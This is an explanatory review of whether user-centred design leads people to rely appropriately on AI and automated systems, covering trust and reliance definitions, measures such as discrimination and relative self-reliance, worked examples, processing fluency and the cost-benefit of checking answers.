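# Usability and trust calibration: does user-centred design lead people to rely on AI systems appropriately?

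## What usability, trust and appropriate reliance mean, and how they are measured

Usability is the extent to which people can reach their goals with a system effectively, efficiently and to their satisfaction. Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and what it can do. Researchers first studied trust calibration among people who supervised autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. It now also matters for AI systems that suggest a diagnosis or answer questions in ordinary language, because users have to decide whether to accept the answers.

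Making a system easier and more pleasant to use might well increase people's trust in it, but the added trust might extend to its mistakes as much as to its right answers. Designers often assume both that better usability increases trust and that more trust is good, but these are separate claims. Telling whether the added trust is warranted requires careful definitions and even more careful measurement.

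### Usability and user-centred design

The standard definition of usability comes from part 11 of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018). It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses to the system meet their needs and expectations.

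Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use, not a property of the product. The same chatbot may be usable for a pharmacist who would notice a wrong dose but much less usable for a patient who would not. The definition also includes accuracy, so an interface that leads people to wrong answers is less usable, however pleasant it is. ISO notes that the concept is broader than "ease-of-use" or "user friendliness", but in conversation and in a fair amount of research, people use the term to mean only those things.

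If usability includes getting accurate results, the claim that more usable AI systems lead to better decisions is almost true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if researchers examine the parts of usability separately, for instance by asking whether reducing effort or improving a system's look also helps people catch its errors.

ISO's definitions do not make it entirely clear how to classify those errors. A "use error" is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected, and the user may never notice the error. Accepting a wrong diagnosis from a computer fits that description fairly well. But ISO does not count a system malfunction as a use error, and a wrong diagnosis might be a malfunction, so over-reliance does not fit clearly into either category.

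User-centred design is a way of working. ISO's preferred term is human-centred design, since the work also affects people other than users, but it notes that practitioners often treat the terms as synonyms. Part 210 of the same series, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), sets out four activities:

- understanding the context of use, which produces things like user profiles and descriptions of how people do the task now
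- specifying what users require
- producing design solutions, from rough sketches to working prototypes
- evaluating the designs against the requirements, through usability tests, field reports and surveys.

Teams repeat these steps because many needs become clear only when people react to a prototype. The standard, which ISO reviewed and confirmed as current in 2025, sets out six principles. Designers base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, refine the design through evaluation from the user's point of view, iterate, address the whole user experience, and include people with different skills on the team. None of these principles refers to whether the system's output is correct. A team could therefore follow all six whether it made users' ability to catch the system's mistakes the main thing it tested or never tested it at all.

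"Usability" and "user-centred" therefore cover at least three different things, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

*Ease and appeal* refer to how little effort a system takes and how pleasant it is to use, for example because it has fewer steps, a clean layout, and fluent, friendly language. These qualities don't indicate whether a particular answer is right.

*Access to evidence* means what the user can check, such as a link to the source document, a confidence figure or a record of past errors. These may make a system harder to use, since there is more to read, and they don't necessarily make people feel better about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the AI, while people who made more use of the AI's explanations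 reported higher reliance. This is a correlation, and perhaps people who already doubt the AI are more likely to look for evidence.

*The design process* is the set of activities above. It can produce an interface that is easy to use, rich in evidence, both, or neither.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Most work in this field takes its definition of trust from a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, someone who is certain of the outcome or has nothing to lose does not need trust.

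Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or copying a chatbot's answer into a report. Lee and See used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse may believe from experience that a dosage calculator gives good results, trust it, and intend to use it today, but still work out the dose in her head because the ward is busy and the program takes a minute to open.

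Some researchers define trust differently, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See objected that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. People also sometimes rely on systems they do not much trust, because they have no time or no alternative.

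### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See then separated several ways in which trust can fit a system's capability or fail to.

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Suppose a spelling checker catches nine typing errors in ten. A writer who thinks it catches about nine in ten has calibrated trust. A writer who sends letters without rereading them because the checker found nothing trusts it too much, and one who switches it off as useless trusts it too little.

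Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Weather forecasts are much less accurate two weeks ahead than one day ahead. Someone who is "very sure" of tomorrow's forecast and still "fairly sure" of one for two weeks away has poor resolution, because a large drop in capability has produced only a small drop in trust. That person's trust could still match the forecasts' capability on average.

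Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity. A phone user who lets the voice assistant set timers but checks every name it writes down shows a high degree of it. Temporal specificity is how closely trust changes with the system's capability from one moment or situation to another. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation on the open road but start reading street signs among tall buildings, where the signal is weak.

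Lee and See expected that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity would together reduce both kinds of failure in the use of automation, and they described how displays could support all three. Later researchers have written mostly about calibration. This is a pity, because when a system gives advice case by case, the practical problem is usually knowing which answers to doubt, which depends on resolution and specificity.

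### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. They warned that misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. How well people monitor automation depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how visibly the machine shows its state. They used a third term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain.

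Lee and See give cases of each failure. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

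Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a fault, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who understandably learns to ignore this alarm will miss the real fault when it occurs.

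Appropriate reliance lies between over-reliance and under-reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say people should follow a recommendation if it is correct and override it otherwise, but add that people often cannot do this. By this strict standard, someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 has over-relied on it in the hundredth case, even though they had no sign that it was wrong and made a sensible choice.

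A looser definition avoids the problem: reliance is appropriate when people rely on the system in the kinds of case where it does better than they would, and not in the kinds where it does worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a way to measure something like this. It compares people's decisions with the best result they could get by combining their own prior judgement with the AI's recommendation, and with the results of using the person or the AI alone. The benchmark therefore depends on what a user could have known when deciding, not on hindsight. To use this method, researchers need to know what the user thought before seeing the advice.

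### Questionnaires and counts

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask about it. Participants rate how far they agree with a series of statements about the system, and the researcher averages the ratings. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications that had tried to calibrate trust. It found 16 studies that used the same scale, published in 2000, and many less common scales. Some researchers had written a single question of their own. A single question is less reliable, but it interrupts the task less, which matters when the participant is flying a simulator.

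Ratings of trust predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely on the AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Measures of general attitudes may be more misleading. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low, so a designer using the scale to find the people at risk would have picked the wrong group.

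Some researchers instead measure users' behaviour. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. For estimates on a scale, the weight of advice is the share of the distance between the user's first estimate and the AI's figure that the user moves. If a buyer guesses that a house will sell for 300,000, the AI suggests 340,000 and the buyer settles on 330,000, the weight of advice is 0.75.

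*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that all of these measures describe how much people rely on the AI, not whether they should. A user who accepts all of the AI's advice gets a perfect agreement fraction, even if some of it is wrong. To measure appropriateness, a researcher has to know which advice was right, then measure separately how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The difference between these rates is called discrimination.

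### Four interfaces to the same system

An invented example shows what the separate counts reveal. An AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 of them right. A user who rejects an answer gives the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer produces a correct decision. Four groups of users see the same answers, each through a different interface. Interface A is plain. B is smoother and more pleasant. C shows how reliable the system is on each kind of question. D is also plain, but its users have been told that the system is right 80% of the time. The last column applies a penalty of 1 for each rejected right answer and 5 for each accepted wrong answer.

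| Interface | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct final decisions | Discrimination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 | 35 points | 60 |
| B, smoother | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 | 15 points | 84 |
| C, shows reliability | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 86 | 60 points | 38 |
| D, matched average | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 68 | 0 points | 96 |

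B's users accept 92 answers instead of 68 and make 80 correct decisions instead of 72, and we can suppose that they rate their trust higher. B looks like a success on these measures, but 8 of the 24 additional answers its users accept are wrong, and discrimination falls from 35 points to 15. Users would also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer, because the four wrong answers they reject are offset by four right ones they also reject.

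Whether B is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. B is better than A if both kinds are equally harmful, but A is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. If it is five times as harmful, the total harm is 60 for A's users (20 right answers rejected, plus 8 wrong ones accepted at 5 each) and 84 for B's users, who would do better by rejecting every answer, for a total of 80. B would be acceptable for film recommendations, but with drug interactions, accepting a wrong answer is surely much more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

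The fall in discrimination can overstate how much worse people became at telling right from wrong. When people accept nearly everything, both acceptance rates are close to 100%, so the difference in percentage points shrinks even if that ability has hardly changed. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. Its index of ability, d′, falls only from 0.93 under A to 0.80 under B, and reaches 1.81 under C. B mainly made people readier to accept. The harm to a patient who gets the wrong drug is the same either way, but the distinction helps the designer locate the problem.

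*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. Adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one fused recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better detection of errors. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow advice more often will raise the overall score.

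Interface D shows that people can accept answers at a rate that matches a system's accuracy and still rely on it poorly. Its users accept 80% of the answers of a system that is right 80% of the time, but they accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. They therefore make fewer correct decisions than any other group, and would have done better to accept everything. In Lee and See's terms, the level of their trust is calibrated, but there is no resolution. C's users accept 78 answers, nearly as many as D's 80, but make 18 more correct decisions.

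### The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, notes that acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, even when measured separately, cannot show whether people told right advice from wrong or merely happened to agree with the system.

For example, Interface A's figures could come from users who never look at the advice. If, on their own, they correctly answer 60 of the 80 questions the system gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong, their answers match the system's on 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones, as in the table. Their discrimination is then 35 points, even though they did not rely on the system at all.

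Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two ratios that need the user's first answer, given before the advice appears. *Relative AI reliance* takes the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and is the share of them in which the user switched to the right advice. *Relative self-reliance* takes the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and is the share in which the user kept the right answer. As formulas:

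relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ (right switches + wrong refusals to switch)

relative self-reliance = right refusals to switch ÷ (right refusals to switch + wrong switches)

The users who ignored the advice score 0% on relative AI reliance, since they switched in none of the 20 cases where they should have, and 100% on relative self-reliance. A second group can reach the same final totals differently. Alone, they get 48 of the 80 questions where the system is right, and they switch to the right advice in 12 of the other 32. On the 20 questions where the system is wrong, they start with 15 right answers and abandon 3 of them after seeing the advice. They also end up accepting 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Their ratios are 37.5% and 80%, and the advice has raised their correct decisions from 63 to 72, while the first group's total did not change.

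With a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each right or wrong, eight outcomes are possible. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out how the different measures classify them:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | By final answer and advice only | By the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
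| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrong self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | right AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | wrong AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | right self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

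The ratios leave out the half of the rows in which the user and the system agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the ratios, explains that the final answer in these cases is not a clear sign of reliance. The ratios therefore exclude cases where a user makes a mistake, sees the system make the same one and feels confirmed in it.

One ratio can also change without the other. *Explain To Decide* reports that in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected relative AI reliance, which concerns how people respond to good advice, but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, which concerns whether they resist bad advice. A single score for appropriate reliance would have hidden this difference.

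Researchers have taken up the ratios quickly. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten of the studies looked only at the final answer and the advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a third scheme, which labels all eight outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Plain accuracy was still the most common measure overall, appearing in 16 studies.

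In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first on their own and then again with the advice. Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes people think before they accept anything, so this method may well improve the behaviour it is meant to measure. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have not written down their own answer beforehand. A very accurate system also creates a statistical problem, because cases in which the user is right and the system is wrong become rare, and relative self-reliance is then calculated from a handful of decisions.

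### Weak points in the measurements

The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues is the best guide to how researchers had studied trust calibration up to late 2022. It included only publications that considered users' trust in relation to what the system could do. Wischnewski and colleagues read more than a thousand papers and kept 96, only two of them from medicine. They excluded many health care papers because the researchers had tried to increase users' trust regardless of the system's actual capability.

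Even among the 96, the most common method was weak. Researchers gave one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, and concluded that trust was calibrated if the first group reported more of it. Wischnewski and colleagues call this a relative measure and advise against it. Suppose people rate their trust at 6 out of 7 for a system that is right 95% of the time, and at 5 out of 7 for one that is right 55% of the time. The better system gets the higher rating, and the difference may be statistically significant, but people trust the poor system far too much, and the test cannot show this.

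A better method correlates trust with reliability as the reliability changes. This shows how sensitive people are to changes, though very sensitive people may overreact. The most direct method defines ideal behaviour in advance and measures how far people depart from it. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand images over to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability, the researchers could work out that handing over 18 images was too many and 10 too few. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a measure of this kind. Its results can be ambiguous, because people who delegate too much may just want less work. It also works much better for systems that give advice than for systems that take over, which the user can only accept or refuse as a whole.

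Even with better technique, trust and capability would have no common unit. Trust is a rating on a psychological scale, and capability is something like a percentage of right answers, so a trust score of 5 out of 7 cannot be called too high or too low for a system with 80% accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues recommend using validated questionnaires together with behavioural measures, and deciding before the study starts what will count as too much or too little trust.

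They also found that 61 of the studies took place in laboratories, 40 online and none in the field. Few recruited experts, even for tasks that call for them, such as baggage screening. In Raees and Papangelis's later sample, 20 of the 22 studies likewise used lay people or crowd workers. Researchers have learned most of what they know about calibration from people who were doing an unfamiliar task for an hour and would not suffer if it went wrong, although vulnerability is part of the definition of trust.

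Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Trust calibration concerns an attitude and appropriate reliance concerns behaviour, but they argue that researchers measure both in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the system is and counting how often users follow it. Some researchers report this count as evidence about trust, while others report it as evidence about reliance.

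The criticism fits recent experiments on AI advice better than it fits the older research on automation. In the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, the usual evidence of calibration was a difference in trust ratings, and only 18 of the 96 papers compared behaviour with an ideal. But when experimenters infer trust from acceptance, their results cannot show whether trust *caused* the acceptance, which anyone hoping to improve decisions by making a system more likeable needs to know. Studies that collect ratings and behaviour separately are more useful for this question, even when the ratings are crude.

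Benk and Sokol argue that trust can be called calibrated only if somebody knows which answers were correct, and for many real decisions nobody does. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take in fog with a storm coming. The tool correctly names the shorter path, and the hiker follows it, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. By the usual measure, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately, but might have done better to wait or turn back, which neither the hiker nor the tool mentioned. Benk and Sokol concede that measuring trust calibration is useful where the options and the right answer are known. Raees and Papangelis raise a related difficulty about systems that write text. An answer may be partly right, or right for one reader and useless to another, and a user can edit it instead of accepting or rejecting it. They write that the measures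 for such cases are still highly underexplored.

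## Why ease of use could improve or distort trust

If people accept more of a system's answers after a redesign, the increase alone does not show why. Psychologists and engineers have proposed several mechanisms, most of them long before chatbots became common. Some imply that a more usable system makes people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, while others imply that it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

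### Trust by analysis, by analogy and by feeling

Lee and See argued that people come to trust automation in three ways. They weigh evidence about what the system does (analytic), they judge it by its category or by rules and reputation (analogical), and they respond emotionally when it meets or violates their expectations (affective). A hospital pharmacist might trust a new dosing program because she has compared fifty of its doses with her own, because she knows other good programs from the same maker, or because it has never given her an unpleasant surprise.

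Only the analytic way requires evidence about this particular program. Lee and See thought that people seldom do a full analysis, and that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. Reputation can be a fair guide but can also be wrong. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay.

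Lee and See also found that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, features such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation strongly affected how credible websites seemed. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

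But the look of a display can also carry information. In another experiment, each source's brightness on a screen showed how reliable it was, and people gave the reliable sources more weight. Lee and See wanted displays to show, in a form people can understand, how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Their account therefore predicts that a more polished look will make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, while showing clearly what the automation can do will help them accept the right advice and reject the wrong.

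Trust and use also reinforce each other. People who distrust a system rarely use it, so they learn little about it and their trust has little chance to grow, while people who trust it use it, see it work and trust it more. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to leave the automation on and another to run everything by hand. An easy first session might well create that difference, which is good if the system is worth using.

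This loop corrects excessive trust only if people notice failures. Operators may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In the experiments Lee and See reviewed, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, but people who also had other tasks missed many when the automation was highly reliable. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

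Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They distinguished *trustworthy* automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from *trustable* automation, which helps people match their reliance to what it can do. The two goals can conflict, because the best-performing algorithms are sometimes very hard to understand. Suppose one program makes 5 errors in 100 cases and its users catch 1 of them. A simpler program makes 8 errors in the same cases, but its users can follow its reasoning and catch 5. Fewer errors then go uncaught with the simpler program (3) than with the more accurate one (4).

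### Ease of use as one influence among many

In a later review, also called *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) covered 101 papers containing 127 studies, from January 2002 to June 2013. They included only experiments in which people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the influences on trust into three layers.

*Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the task, workload and risk, and on passing states such as mood and self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from what a person knows about the system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programmers' tools, explains that learned trust has an initial part, based on factors such as brand reputation and experience with similar systems, and a dynamic part that changes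 during use.

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists the design features in Hoff and Bashir's recommendations as ease of use, appearance, communication, transparency and level of control. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), in this model features such as appearance and communication style affect trust only to the extent that people think they affect performance.

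This is narrower than Lee and See's view, in which feelings can raise trust directly. If the narrower view is right, a person who finds a program easy to use will trust it more only if she takes the ease as a sign that it works well. That inference is sometimes reasonable, because a company that tested its menus carefully may have tested its calculations carefully too. It is weaker for a chatbot, because the convenience of the chat window is very little evidence of how accurately the model behind it answers tax questions, and it doesn't help the user identify which answers are wrong.

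### Adoption is a different goal from calibration

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced the technology acceptance model, the best-known theory of why people take up a technology. The model is based on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be "free of effort".

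Davis found that perceived ease of use correlated with current use at r = 0.45 in one study and with future use at r = 0.59 in another. Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both. His analysis suggested that ease might increase use indirectly, by making people judge a system more useful. *Technology Acceptance Model*, an article on these measures, notes that people reported or predicted their own use. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, later combined the technology acceptance model with trust in the seller to explain why people intend to buy from a website.

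Davis's model does not include a system's accuracy as a separate factor. This matters little for a word processor, because the writer can see what is on the page. But a person can find a medical chatbot useful and easy, consult it every day, and accept all its mistakes. Under the model, this would be successful adoption. The model predicts that people will use easier systems more, and so will presumably accept more of both their right and their wrong advice, but it does not predict how well people will tell the two apart.

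By contrast, *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) starts from how accurately people assess a system. Only people who assess it accurately can base their trust on adequate expectations of what it can and cannot do.

The sensible goal depends on the product. Sheridan describes an espresso machine that a buyer returns because she cannot work out how to use it, and the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, where statistical reliability is critical and the interaction hardly matters. Adoption is a sensible goal for the espresso machine's maker. It is also reasonable for an advice system that outperforms its users in almost every kind of case, since more use would then mostly be appropriate reliance.

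Some designers try to increase trust itself. *Trustworthy Transparency by Design* (2021) describes an interface designed to foster trust through beauty, feedback and usability. It has a symmetric layout, large numbers, modern typography and a single page that scrolls without reloading. The designers also tried to make its feedback more accurate and explicit, which could help people judge the system. They count the typography as a way to foster trust too, although it could not help people make that judgment.

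### What is easy to read seems truer

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

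Repetition has a similar effect, because people are more likely to think a statement is true if it is familiar. Researchers have replicated this finding more than 50 times since 1977, according to *Is it all about the feeling?*. *Illusory implications* sets out two explanations. One is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The other is that people at first believe any idea they think about and need a further step to reject it. If the second explanation alone were true, clear typography would not affect belief. The ink experiment favours the first, at least for legibility, because people saw each statement only once.

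Fluency also affects trust in people. *Make It Short and Easy* found that people placed more trust in users with simple usernames, beyond what those users' objective reputations could explain.

However, other cues can override fluency. In the first experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people relied entirely on the source's credibility, and pictures that should have made the statements easier to process made no difference. This is only partly reassuring for AI advice. A chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source, so its credibility cannot help anyone tell them apart.

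Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that fluency used to be a useful cue. Polished writing took education and editing, so it suggested some competence. Producing it with a language model takes almost no effort, whether the content is true or false.

Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate three short academic summaries each, from 0 for completely fabricated to 10 for completely factual. Some of the summaries were fabricated, such as an account of silk production under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. With no other information, people gave the fabricated summaries an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of fluency, because all the summaries were fluent. The study also excluded experts, and non-experts might have done just as badly with clumsy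 prose.

When a sidebar showed how many of a summary's claims had supporting evidence, the averages were 3.93 for invented summaries and 8.08 for true ones. The gap may partly reflect the topics, since the invented summaries with a sidebar were all about matcha, while those without one were about silk or matcha. More importantly, the researchers set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right. When they tried the automated version on 200 AI answers, it scored 0.535 at separating false answers from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because people find the sidebar so persuasive, it would do harm if it used those scores.

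Fluency matters less when readers can compare an answer with something else. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) sets out two competing hypotheses about AI translation. Readers might prefer a smooth translation because it is easy to read, or the one that keeps more of the meaning if they can compare it with the original. The second hypothesis requires that readers have access to the original and are willing to look at it.

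### Automatic judgement or a choice about effort

Dual-process theory may explain why people often do not check AI answers. It distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. System 1 relies on shortcuts such as fluency, so if an answer reads smoothly and nothing seems odd, people may never switch to System 2. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) uses the theory to explain why people get worse at detecting AI-written text as they go on. In this account, sustained effort tires them, and they fall back on faster but less accurate cues.

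In this account, people over-rely on AI systems almost by default, and an easier-to-use interface makes the problem worse. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to counter this by interrupting people and making them think.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is not inevitable. In their view, people choose, not necessarily consciously, between relying on the AI and making the effort to check it or do the task themselves. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences.

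Five studies tested the theory that people over-rely on AI less when checking its answers takes less effort or earns them more. The 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more, and people also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers earned more money. Mazes suit this theory well because anyone can check a route by following it, whereas a patient cannot check a diagnosis so easily.

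The two accounts are partly compatible, since System 2 thinking takes effort and people may well avoid it for that reason, but they suggest different designs. If people choose how much to check, a designer can leave that choice to them and make checking easier, which usability specialists know how to do.

### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule expresses this cost-benefit account. A user checks an answer when

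perceived chance of error × loss from accepting an error > effort of checking

with the loss and the effort in the same units. The effort can be considerable. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that people check AI answers by comparing them with trusted sources, consulting several models or asking local experts, all of which take time and thought.

Suppose that a system is wrong in 10% of its answers, an accepted error costs 20 units, and checking takes 1 unit of effort and always finds the error. These invented figures show how two changes to the interface affect checking:

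| Interface | Perceived chance of error | Expected loss without checking | Effort | Does the user check? | Actual cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 1 | Yes | 100 |
| Polished | 0.04 | 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 | 1 | No | 200 |
| Polished, with a good source viewer | 0.04 | 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | 50 |

The polish has not changed the answers, but the user now thinks errors are unlikely enough that she stops checking. Ten errors per 100 answers get through and do 200 units of harm, whereas checking took 100 units of effort. The source viewer halves that effort, so she starts checking again, even though she still underestimates the chance of error. Both changes improve usability in the everyday sense, but they have opposite effects on whether she checks.

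Polish can also help. If the system is wrong once in 100 answers but the user thinks it is wrong ten times in 100, she spends 100 units on checking those answers to avoid a loss of 20. Polish that lowers her estimate to four in 100 makes her stop checking, which saves 80 units. But this is luck, because the polish would have lowered her estimate just as much if the system had been much worse.

The rule becomes stricter if checking can miss errors. If the source viewer helps her find only half the errors, the expected benefit of checking is 0.04 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than the effort of 0.5, so she does not check. A viewer therefore has to make errors easy to spot as well as sources quick to open.

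*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about programmers who review code written by AI: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." Accepting code without reading it takes almost no effort, so verification can be cheaper only if the comparison includes the harm from missed bugs. A reviewer may not count that harm if someone else has to deal with it.

The rule also implies that careful people will miss some errors. Lee and See mention that operators who overlook failures may be monitoring about as much as they should, given the effort monitoring takes and how rarely the automation fails. Accepting one error is therefore weak evidence that someone trusted the system too much.

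### The case for usability and the case against

The best case for usability has four parts, and each depends on a premise that may fail.

Usability can make checking easier. If one click opens the source at the right sentence, and people do click, they should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. *VArify* (2026) warns that making evidence available does not ensure that people scrutinise it. It cites a finding by Li and colleagues that even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could over-trust a language model's wrong output when it came with helpful-looking visualisations. The presence of a source viewer could similarly make errors seem less likely. In the example above, if it lowered the perceived chance of error from 0.04 to 0.02, the user would expect a loss of 0.4 and would stop checking, even though checking now takes less effort.

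NHS Education for Scotland's *Digital Technology* points out that good interfaces also prevent mistakes in operating the system. Suppose a dose calculator gives 8 wrong results in 100, 6 because nurses enter the patient's weight in the wrong units and 2 because of a fault in its formula. A clearer form that reduces the 6 to 1 raises the share of correct results from 92% to 97%, so nurses would be right to trust the results more. This is perhaps the strongest argument for usability, because it improves the results themselves. But the formula is still faulty, and nurses who rarely see a wrong result may stop looking for one.

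People who find a system easy to use will probably use it more and so have more chances to learn where it fails. How well they learn this depends on whether they can see the failures. An overflowing tank makes an automatic pump's failure obvious, but someone who asks a chatbot 100 questions, gets 10 wrong answers and notices only 2 of them may reasonably conclude that it is wrong 2% of the time. More use will not correct her estimate if she keeps missing the same share of errors.

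Finally, usability can reduce under-reliance. People may reject a system that gives good advice because it is slow or confusing, and so lose its benefits. Making it easier to use is clearly worthwhile when the system is much better than its users. But when it is better only at some tasks, people who had avoided it may now accept its wrong advice as well as its good advice, as users of the smoother interface did in the earlier four-interface example.

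## Surveys linking usability ratings to trust

Researchers have asked people about usability and trust after they used systems such as spaceflight software, workplace tools and ChatGPT. People who find a system easier or more pleasant to use usually say they trust it more, though it is much less clear why. These surveys record only people's opinions of a system, so they cannot show whether people accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

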